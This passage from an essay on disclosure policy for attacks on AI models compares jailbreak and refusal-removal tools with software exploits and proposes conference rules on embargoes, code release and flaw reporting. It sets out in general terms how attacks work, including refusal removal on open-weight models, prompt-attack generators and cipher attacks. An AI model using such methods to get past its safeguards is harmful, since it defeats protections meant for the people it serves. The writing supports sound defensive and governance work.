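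GitHub then asked for comments on its rules. Tenable's *GitHub's Role in and Responsibility to the Security Community* argued that the removal had put defenders at a disadvantage, because they could no longer study the exploit on the site to learn how to detect or block it, while attackers kept breaking into servers. In June 2021 GitHub adopted a policy that permits exploit code but not direct support for unlawful attacks, which is now also relevant to tools like Heretic. In rare cases, GitHub may restrict specific exploit code if attackers are using the site to deliver it in an ongoing campaign.

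The Exchange patches were free and public, but each organization had to install them on its own servers, and many had not done so when the exploit appeared. Hutchins was worried about those organizations, while Ormandy was worried about the ones that needed the exploit code to test their defenses. People who disagree about publishing software exploits usually divide this way, and both sides assume that the owner of a vulnerable system wants to fix it.

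### Testing the analogy condition by condition

The case for Metasploit depends on several conditions. Vendors must be able to patch the flaw, and users must install the patch. Defenders must be able to run the tool on their own systems and act on the results. Flaws must be separate, so that patching one doesn't leave the rest of the product open to the same attack. Attackers who lose one way in must also have no other that is just as easy, because otherwise the patch adds little protection.

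| Condition | Ordinary software | Closed AI service | Hosted open-weight model | Weights in an attacker's hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor can patch | Usually | Yes, though often only in part | The host can change what surrounds the model | No |
| Users install the patch | Some in days, others in years | They don't need to | They don't need to, if the host acts | The user is the attacker |
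| Defenders can test their own systems | Yes | The company can | Hosts and deployers can | Only the developer, before release |
| Flaws are separate and repairable | Mostly | In part | In part, with filters | Not for trained refusals |
| Attackers lack a cheaper route | Sometimes | Often not | Often not | Rarely, for popular models |

Patches reach users more reliably in a closed service than in ordinary software. Microsoft could not install its Exchange patches for everyone, while Anthropic's new filter for Claude Fable 5 covered every user as soon as the company turned it on. If patch delivery were the only condition for published attacks to help defenders, they should help closed services more than they ever helped ordinary software.

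Fixes for jailbreaks are less complete than software patches, though. A patch for one of the Exchange flaws removes that flaw from every server that installs the patch. A filter trained on one jailbreak also catches many variations, but attackers can combine the same ideas in new ways. Software has a milder version of this problem, because a large program still contains many other flaws after a vendor repairs one. Eric Rescorla, whose work Arora and colleagues discuss, argued in 2004 that finding and fixing flaws did not noticeably improve software quality, and so did not justify the harm of disclosing them. The large number of flaws found with AI will test that argument further, since people can now search a program far more thoroughly.

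Trained refusals meet the condition least well. Arditi and colleagues found a single feature behind them, which is closer to one flaw shared by the whole class of products than to a list of separate bugs, and no vendor has a patch for it.

A hospital can use Metasploit to attack its own network and then fix the weaknesses it finds. If it offers patients a chatbot, it can use a prompt-attack generator in the same way. The staff can learn what a hostile user could get from the chatbot, add filters or limit what it can do, and run the test again. This works with both open-weight and closed models, as long as the hospital or its host controls the system around the model.

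The same hospital learns from a safeguard-removal tool that someone with a copy of the model can strip its refusals. But patients who use the chatbot cannot alter the hospital's copy, and people who strip the refusals do so on their own copies, which the hospital has no way to protect. A software exploit usually targets a system that belongs to someone else, so the potential victim has both a reason and an opportunity to install the patch. An attacker who downloads a model's weights owns the vulnerable system and benefits from its weakness.

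In Arora and colleagues' model, this means that θ, the share of systems protected by a patch, stays at zero among the attackers' copies, even after publishing a removal tool lowers C₀. Any benefit from testing new models with the tool goes to those models' future users.

An easier route for attackers can reduce both the harm and the benefit of publishing an attack tool. Fixing a closed service prevents less misuse if attackers can switch to a less protected competitor or an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. A new tool for removing safeguards does little additional harm if copies of equally capable models are already online without them.

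The history of software exploits supports publishing attacks on closed AI services after the developer has had time to respond, and it supports much the same practice for hosts of open-weight models who are willing to make fixes. It offers little support for the argument that new tools for removing safeguards should be published because someone will fix the copies attackers hold.

### Devices that nobody patches

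Defenders of publication reply, with good reason, that much of the world's software goes unpatched too. In Kenna's data, organizations took about 22 days to fix half the flaws in Google and Microsoft products, but around 900 days for Linux and SAP. Over two years, repairs stayed ahead of exploitation throughout for Google and Microsoft, but for only three months for Siemens, which makes industrial equipment. Some routers, cameras and medical devices never get a patch because their makers have stopped supporting them. Allodi (2018), in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, cites research in which attackers used the same exploits for two or three years before replacing them on a large scale.

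Security researchers still widely defend publishing exploits for devices that will never be patched. An owner who cannot patch a router can disconnect it, put a firewall in front of it or replace it, and a working demonstration may persuade a manager to pay for these measures. Garrity notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a directive in the first half of 2026 on the risk from unsupported devices at the edge of government networks. If publishing exploits for these devices is acceptable, the lack of a patch cannot by itself settle whether to publish attack tools for open-weight models.

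The reply works well for companies that build products on open-weight models. Such a company is like the owner of an old router. It may never get a better model from the original developer, but it can add filters, restrict the model's access to other systems or switch to a different model. A public prompt-attack generator can show whether it needs to take any of these steps.

Publishing an attack tool does less to improve defenses when the person who controls the device does not suffer from the attack. In 2016 the author of Mirai, a program that hijacked poorly secured cameras and routers and used them to knock websites offline, published its source code. Other people soon built their own versions. Many owners never noticed that their devices were attacking someone else, so they had little reason to act, and the victims could not repair the devices. Mirai is a closer precedent for tools that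 remove safeguards from open-weight models than an exploit for a company's own server, and it does not support publishing them.

Even Mirai's victims had options that the victims of a misused model lack. Internet providers could find infected devices on their networks and disconnect them or contact their owners, who did not want the infection. Nobody can scan the internet for altered models on private computers, and the people who have them installed them on purpose.

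People at risk from a misused model can still protect themselves. A bank can train its staff to recognize scams, and a software company can fix flaws before a model helps someone exploit them. To decide how urgently to do this, they need to know what models can do without refusals. Evaluators such as FAR.AI and Anthropic have measured this and published the results. A working tool for removing refusals lets others check those measurements, but a bank or software company can act on the results without it.

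## Rules that conferences and journals could adopt

Researchers can report how weak a model's safeguards are without publishing the software they used to defeat them. For now, they mostly decide for themselves what to release, and their choices vary widely. Conferences and journals have some influence over researchers, who need publications for their careers, but none over hobbyists like Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who could release Heretic without asking any reviewer.

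### What authors release now

Four papers from 2026 show the range. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) released all the code and scripts for *TAO-Attack*. In their ethics statement, they cite the code of ethics of ICLR, one of the three main AI conferences, and acknowledge that research like theirs can also help attackers. They write that they took care to present their findings responsibly. The next paragraph, on reproducibility, links to the code, and neither paragraph explains how that care affected the release.

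In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) withheld the exact prompts that worked against models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, because they might help attackers without helping research much. Other researchers can request them. Owiredu-Ashley did not warn the companies, reasoning that the general approaches were already widely known. But the paper lists the release of the testing software and of an AI model that writes attack prompts among its contributions, and withholding the old prompts protects little if anyone can generate new ones.

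Rivasseau (2026) warned Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publishing *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*. Anthropic gave no meaningful reply to emails in April and May, so Rivasseau wrote to individual researchers there, one of whom agreed to pass the report on. OpenAI answered within days. Google did not answer two reports sent through Gemini's built-in reporting tool. The paper appeared in September, about five months after the first report, but Rivasseau will publish the code only once it no longer works. A later Anthropic model included a change that Rivasseau had recommended, though it is unclear whether the report prompted the change.

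In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) chose to fully disclose an attack on open-weight models for two reasons. They expect the paper to matter mostly to attackers with few resources and little understanding of language models, because skilled attackers already have plenty of documented methods. They also hope to inspire research on the weakness, which is hard to fix because any defense has to be inside the model.

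The first reason also gives considerable support to the case against release, because a ready-made attack most helps people with little skill. The second is a good argument for describing the weakness but a weaker one for releasing working code to everyone, because few people develop such defenses.

### What the conferences require

USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, recently tightened its ethics rules and then loosened them. For its 2026 meeting, it required every paper to include an ethics analysis covering each group the research might affect. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) links such rules to complaints that security papers often dealt with ethics inadequately, perhaps because researchers didn't realize what their work could lead to. According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules*, two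 other leading conferences, IEEE S&P and ACM CCS, had also stressed ethical review.

The 2026 rules also required authors to share their artifacts, meaning the code, data and other material behind a paper. According to IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026*, they had to do so in time for the review. Under USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, authors who refused could lose even an accepted paper. USENIX allowed exceptions for good reasons, such as ethical concerns about zero-day exploits (exploits for flaws that have no patch yet), but it expected authors to publish whatever else they could.

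USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) makes the ethics appendix optional for 2027, though the organizers still strongly encourage one and reviewers can reject a paper on ethical grounds. The open-science appendix remains compulsory. In it, authors must explain how to get their artifacts or why they cannot provide them, and "adversarial risk" is an accepted reason. Reviewers can still examine withheld material in confidence. A paper can be accepted only if its authors publish the artifacts they are able to publish.

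Under these rules, a team must explain in writing why it is withholding an attack generator, but it can publish one without discussing ethics unless a reviewer asks.

IEEE S&P puts less pressure on authors to publish code but leaves less time for a delay. For 2027, it strongly encourages authors to share artifacts, and a committee checks whether the artifacts are available, work, and reproduce the results. Authors have a month after acceptance to submit the final version, which the conference publishes immediately for anyone to read. The *Call for Papers* for AsiaCCS, a smaller security conference, requires an open-science appendix from all authors and an ethics appendix only if the work may raise ethical concerns.

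The three main AI conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, have relied more on authors' own statements. In 2025, NeurIPS had authors complete a checklist that covered social harms, access to code, and safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. It encouraged authors to publish code, but reviewers could reject a paper for lacking it only if the code was central to the contribution. ICML required a statement on the work's wider impact. ICLR had authors accept its code of ethics and encouraged separate statements on ethics and reproducibility. Xu and colleagues supplied both statements.

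The demand for code is strongest for attack papers whose main contribution is the tool itself, which are also the papers where restraint matters most. Public benchmarks add to the pressure to release code. Maple and colleagues point out that JailbreakBench makes open release a condition for submitting an attack.

### A novelty test for attacks

Javier Rando, an AI security researcher, argues in a 2025 essay on ICLR Blogposts that researchers should not write most new jailbreak papers. He compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which teams competed for slightly higher scores. Many papers vary a known method on a model that people already know how to jailbreak and report a success rate a few points higher. Such papers teach little about why safeguards fail. Rando notes that researchers who test defenses still mostly use the original automated attack from 2023 rather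 than its slightly better successors.

By Rando's standard, an attack paper deserves a place at a major conference if it breaks a defense or model that its makers claim is robust, or if it examines a new kind of system, such as one that handles images or acts on a user's behalf. A paper that only offers another fictional scenario or way of disguising a request would not qualify. A small change that gets around the latest fix would not qualify either, because such fixes are already known to leave the underlying weakness in place.

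Rando responds to three objections. The first is that people judge the importance of their own work badly, so reviewers should help judge it. Rando agrees that this is a problem and suggests asking colleagues while a project is still taking shape. The second is that minor papers train newcomers and build up knowledge that may one day lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this but would rather newcomers worked on more promising problems. The third is that systems are becoming harder to jailbreak. Rando replies that most of this progress comes from the extra components around closed services, and that researchers have still broken every system in some way.

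A conference could turn Rando's standard into a rule by having reviewers ask what an attack paper teaches that earlier ones did not. This would add little work, since reviewers already judge novelty. Authors often defend publication by saying that their attack adds little danger because the vulnerability is well known. Under this rule, reviewers could ask what the paper adds to knowledge if that is true.

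The test would exclude some useful work. Developers need to know whether an old attack still works on new models, and a paper that checks this carefully may contain no new idea. Conferences could accept such papers as measurement studies.

A novelty test also measures what a paper adds to knowledge, not how dangerous it is. An attack that breaks a promising new safeguard passes easily, even though it may do the most harm. A simple program that automates a two-year-old method fails the test, but its developers can still put it online the same day. Heretic's popularity shows that such a program may matter more to users than the original paper did.

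### A release statement for each kind of attacker

Conferences could replace general remarks about dual use with a short form on which authors state who would gain from each item they want to publish. The form would cover people who can only send requests to a hosted model, customers who can train a closed model, people who hold the weights, and people who download models that others have altered. For each group, authors would state what its members can already do, what the paper, code, prompts or altered weights would add, and who could respond. Most of the questions would come from Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, such as whether attackers would have found the method anyway.

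Answering item by item would have revealed the problem with Owiredu-Ashley's release, which withheld the prompts but included the model that writes them. It would also have led Dotsinski and Eustratiadis to explain why unskilled attackers needed the code as well as the paper.

The form would add perhaps a page of writing for authors and some extra time for reviewers. A conference could limit this work by requiring the form only for attack generators. The USENIX organizers expect most papers that use established methods to need little ethical analysis, and want that effort to go to new or substantial risks.

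The most likely failure is that authors copy a standard paragraph from one paper to the next. They are also judging their own work, and outside advice can help with that. Before publishing their benchmark, Maple and colleagues showed the preliminary results and their disclosure plan to outside experts. Some of the advice favored publishing more. Child-safety experts wanted separate results for each model on sexual exploitation, because organizations that fight it could use them. Maple and colleagues expect to publish those results later, once they can report how accurate the results are.

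### Code for reviewers first, then on request

Another rule would have reviewers run an attack generator in confidence to confirm the results, and would require other researchers to apply for the code after publication. USENIX Security's 2027 rules already allow this kind of confidential review. For restricting access after publication, Maple and colleagues suggest secure archives, confidential appendices and checks by independent organizations. They also suggest timestamped submissions, so that researchers can prove they were first without publishing everything. They cite SORRY-Bench, a set of test prompts whose creators already restrict access to it.

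Somebody has to decide who gets the code. Owiredu-Ashley invites requests to the author, which is simple, but authors change jobs, stop answering email or favor their friends. A committee would be fairer but would need staff. If it required a university or company address, it would exclude many independent researchers. It could judge the proposed project instead, but that takes longer, and a dishonest applicant can write a good proposal.

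Each recipient also makes a leak more likely. As an invented example, suppose each one has an independent chance q of leaking the code within a year. The chance that at least one of n recipients does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 2%, the chance of a leak is about 18% with 10 recipients and 64% with 50. Restricting access to a popular tool therefore delays a leak but will not keep the tool secret forever.

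Capable programmers may not need a leak, because they can write the code themselves from a good paper. In a 2024 paper, Arditi and colleagues explained where refusals come from, and it took about a year for someone else to automate their removal. Restricting code mostly holds back people who could run a program but not write one. Restricting a safeguard-removal tool still has some value as long as nobody has released an equivalent.

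A trusted organization could keep an attack tool, run it on a new model for anyone who asks, and return the measurements. For many purposes, researchers do not need their own copy. Developers could test whether a new safeguard holds, and independent researchers could check developers' claims. The organization would need money and powerful computers, and developers would have to trust it with unreleased weights.

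### What an embargo can achieve without a patch

In coordinated disclosure, an embargo is the wait between warning maintainers about a flaw and disclosing it publicly. *ChainAgent* (2026), a paper on automatically finding flaws in web applications, used an embargo of at least 90 days for new flaws and did not release its tool's source code. *P2Patch* (2026), a paper on automated repairs, withholds working exploits until the affected project ships a fix. Until then it publishes only the general type of weakness, the rule used to confirm it, and overall results.

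With open weights, waiting for a fix would mean waiting forever. An embargo on an attack against an open-weight model therefore needs an end date that does not depend on a patch. Before that date, it can still help three groups:

- **Hosts** can add a filter against a new prompt attack before the public learns of it.
- **Developers with a model close to release** can try the attack on it, retrain the refusals or postpone the release.
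- **Deployers** can add protections of their own or choose another model, as long as somebody tells them that a weakness exists. A short public warning without details would reach far more of them than private letters.

The second benefit depends on when the embargo ends relative to the model's release. If a developer plans to publish weights in four months, a 90-day embargo that starts today ends before the developer has finished, while a 150-day embargo leaves time to finish the work and release a better model. A conference could let researchers and developers agree on a later date, but the embargo would need a maximum length. Otherwise, a developer could suppress the paper by repeatedly postponing the release.

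Delay alone also prevents some misuse, because models become outdated. If attackers lose interest in a model after a year, delaying a tool's publication by 90 days prevents about a quarter of the successful attacks the tool would otherwise have added, provided nobody else releases the same attack first. If the model stays useful to attackers for ten years, the same delay makes little difference.

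Delaying publication can hurt researchers, since another team may publish first and get the credit. It can also hurt deployers if they keep trusting a safeguard that a few people know is broken. Each additional host or developer who hears of the attack may leak it. This risk is serious for open-weight models because anyone can become a host, including people who would want to use the attack.

An embargo also fails if the authors have already posted the paper. AI researchers commonly post preprints on arXiv, a public server for papers, before or during review, and USENIX explicitly allows this. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis posted their paper in January 2026, about half a year before an ICML workshop published it. ICLR has for years made anonymous submissions public during review, so it would need a private route for embargoed papers.

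Authors cannot easily undo a posting on arXiv, because it keeps earlier versions when they replace a paper. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026), a study of the ethics of research on arXiv, notes that authors cannot always fix problems discovered later. It also warns that alerting people to exposed information can draw more attention to it.

To have any effect, the rule would have to apply from the first public version of a paper instead of from acceptance. Authors would confirm at submission that they had given the required notice before posting anything, and the conference could reject papers from those who had not. The rule would work best if several conferences adopted it, because authors could otherwise submit to whichever had the loosest requirements. It would also need an exception for people who did not know about it when they posted, many of whom would be students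 and newcomers.

USENIX Security now offers an embargo that delays its own publication of an accepted paper until the conference opens, which can mean about half a year for papers from the first round. Authors may still post the paper elsewhere during that time.

### Pairing an attack with a defense or a measurement

A conference could require every attack paper to include something defenders can use, such as a filter for a prompt attack. The request is reasonable because Peng and colleagues showed that one example of an attack can be enough to train a filter that also stops many variations. The drawback is that people who are good at attacks would have to spend time on defenses or find partners who would.

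Authors may also add a weak defense to satisfy the rule. Rando wants the field to hold defenses to a high standard, and AutoAttack's results for image classifiers show why. A bad filter is worse than none if a company relies on it. Reviewers would therefore have to require authors to try to break their own defense, including with attacks they did not use to build it.

Nobody has a reliable defense against tools that remove safeguards, so conferences and journals could more realistically require measurements than a defense. Researchers could report which safeguards lasted longest, how much effort it took to remove them, and how much more dangerous the altered model was. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis note that other researchers have proposed defenses that work inside the model, but they know of no published test of those defenses against attacks like theirs. A conference could have asked them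 to run that test. The results would have shown developers which defense to try first, and readers could use them without having the attack code.

### Ethics reviewers who can set conditions

Somebody has to apply these rules. USENIX lists an ethics committee with its own chair among the organizers of the 2027 conference. The conference can also accept a paper on the condition that the authors make certain changes, which a reviewer called a shepherd then checks. Ethics reviewers could use the same procedure to set conditions on the release of attack tools. They might require authors to notify hosts, wait until a certain date, publish the measurements without the code, or leave out an interface that lets beginners run the attack.

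This is more flexible than a choice between acceptance and rejection, but good ethics reviewers are scarce. They would have to understand the attack, know which similar tools are already public, and judge what unskilled people could do with the new one. NeurIPS received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025, so ethics reviewers could study only the few papers that others flagged. Committees would sometimes disagree about similar tools, and authors would have some reason to resent that.

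The reviewers' power also ends soon after publication. At USENIX Security, a committee checks that authors have made available the code they promised to publish. The call for papers describes no similar check that withheld code stays private, and authors could upload it a year later without anyone at the conference noticing. A conference could treat this as misconduct and refuse the authors' future papers, but it could not recall the code.

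### Where researchers can send a report

A rule that authors must notify developers works only if the developers accept reports. Rivasseau's experience with Google fits the complaint of Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who tried the reporting functions in Google's products. They found no way to report a jailbreak method rather than a single bad answer, and no promise that anyone would respond. Google has said that disclosure programs are not the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples.

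Researchers also take a legal risk. Testing whether a model will produce harmful answers violates most developers' terms of use, and the promises that protect people who report ordinary security flaws may not cover jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to make four changes now:

- Nondisclosure agreements should cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and tell governments and other affected developers.
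- Developers should publish the criteria they use to grade a jailbreak's severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Reporting programs should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Companies should regularly share jailbreak data and fixes with one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already arranged an agreement for this.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse modeled on CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws. It would receive reports from vetted researchers, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected company and relevant government body at once, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the researchers publish, pay them from a fund supported by the developers, and report how quickly each company fixed its models. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale could form part of that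 standard.

The plan depends on developers' cooperation, and they have reasons to refuse. A public record of serious jailbreaks could embarrass them or help someone sue them. A clearinghouse would also hold working attacks that criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal.

Some of the infrastructure for reporting flaws already exists. In March 2025, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presented a call by 34 experts for better protection of outside researchers and a shared way to report flaws. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed the reporting system presented in *FLARE-AI* after comparing 12 existing systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, and eight coordinated with other organizations. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Many of the AI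 researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports.

FLARE-AI replaces the separate forms with one form that has six required questions and shows others only if they apply. It turns the answers into a standard report that software can read, and suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should receive it. People can also download the report and send it themselves. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the system on July 1, when it was still a demonstration and only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly.

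CERT/CC and platforms that host models can both receive FLARE-AI reports. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts review the report with a team that specializes in AI security, and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think it necessary. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, the standard identifier for software flaws, and publish a note for users of the affected product.

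The notes and the wide distribution are the most useful parts for open-weight models, because hundreds of companies may have built products on the same weights and the developer often doesn't know who they are. A public note can reach them anyway. Much of the rest depends on somebody being able to make a repair.

| What a clearinghouse does | Closed service | Open-weight model on a host | Copies people have downloaded |
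|---|---|---|---|
| Takes in reports | The developer can act on them | Each host can act on them | Useful mainly to developers of later models |
| Grades severity | Shows what to fix first | Shows hosts and deployers what to fix first | Helps others decide how urgently to protect themselves |
| Coordinates a fix under embargo | Works well | Works for hosts that cooperate | No fix to coordinate |
| Publishes the time to a fix | Allows comparison of companies | Allows comparison of hosts | Has no meaning |

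For downloaded copies, the clearinghouse could publish other figures, such as how many models a removal method affects and whether each developer's next version resists it better. It should probably not issue a separate note for every open-weight model whose refusals somebody can remove, because nearly all open-weight models would get one and people would soon ignore the notes.

### Two invented submissions

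Suppose a security conference has adopted all these rules and receives two papers on August 25, 2026, the first deadline for USENIX Security '27. It will announce its decisions 100 days later, on December 3.

The first paper presents a prompt-attack generator. It needs only the ability to send requests, and it gets past a new filter that two closed services and several hosts of open-weight models use. The authors want to publish the paper, the code and 500 working jailbreaks.

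The attack passes the novelty test because it defeats a defense that people thought was robust. The authors explain in their release statement that customers of the services and hosts would gain a great deal, but that the companies can respond. People who hold the weights would gain little, because they don't have to use the filter and can remove the refusals in other ways. The authors notify the two companies and the hosts on the day they submit, through FLARE-AI where it works and by email where it doesn't. A 90-day embargo then ends on November 23, before the conference decides.

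Meanwhile, reviewers run the code in confidence. They ask the authors to train an improved filter on some of the jailbreaks, then test it on the rest and on new attacks aimed at it. One company and most of the hosts fix the problem, but the other company never replies. The ethics reviewers let the authors publish the paper and the new filter in December, and the code a month later. They do not let the silent company block publication, because its customers deserve to know and an endless delay would reward it for ignoring the report. The 500 jailbreaks go only to researchers who ask, because a list of prompts to copy helps unskilled attackers more than it helps people who can already run the code.

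The second paper presents a tool that strips the refusals from 20 popular open-weight models with a single command. The tool also defeats a new tamper-resistant safeguard, which one developer has released in a small model and plans to use in a much more capable one in January.

The reviewers find nothing new in the results for the 20 ordinary models, which existing tools can alter just as well, but the defeat of the new safeguard is an important finding. In the release statement, the authors acknowledge that the tool doesn't help attackers who use a hosted model, while people with the weights can use it to alter a model that had resisted them. Others could then download the altered model. Nobody can repair the small model, so the embargo is meant to protect the larger one. The developer learns of the attack in August and has until January to strengthen the safeguard, leave dangerous material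 out of the training data, or delay the release.

The ethics reviewers accept the paper if the authors publish the finding and their measurements, including how long the safeguard lasted, but not the one-command program or any altered weights. Researchers who work on defenses can apply for the code or have a trusted organization run it on their models. The paper comes out in January, or in March at the latest if the developer postpones the release. The reviewers expect someone to rebuild the tool from the paper eventually, but accept that risk because other developers would otherwise adopt a safeguard that does not work.

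If the authors had put the program on GitHub in July, GitHub's rules on exploit code would probably have allowed it, and the conference could have done much less. If it had refused the paper, people would still have had copies of the tool, and developers would have lost a careful account of why the safeguard failed. The reviewers might reasonably have published the finding anyway and enforced the rule by barring the authors from submitting for a year.
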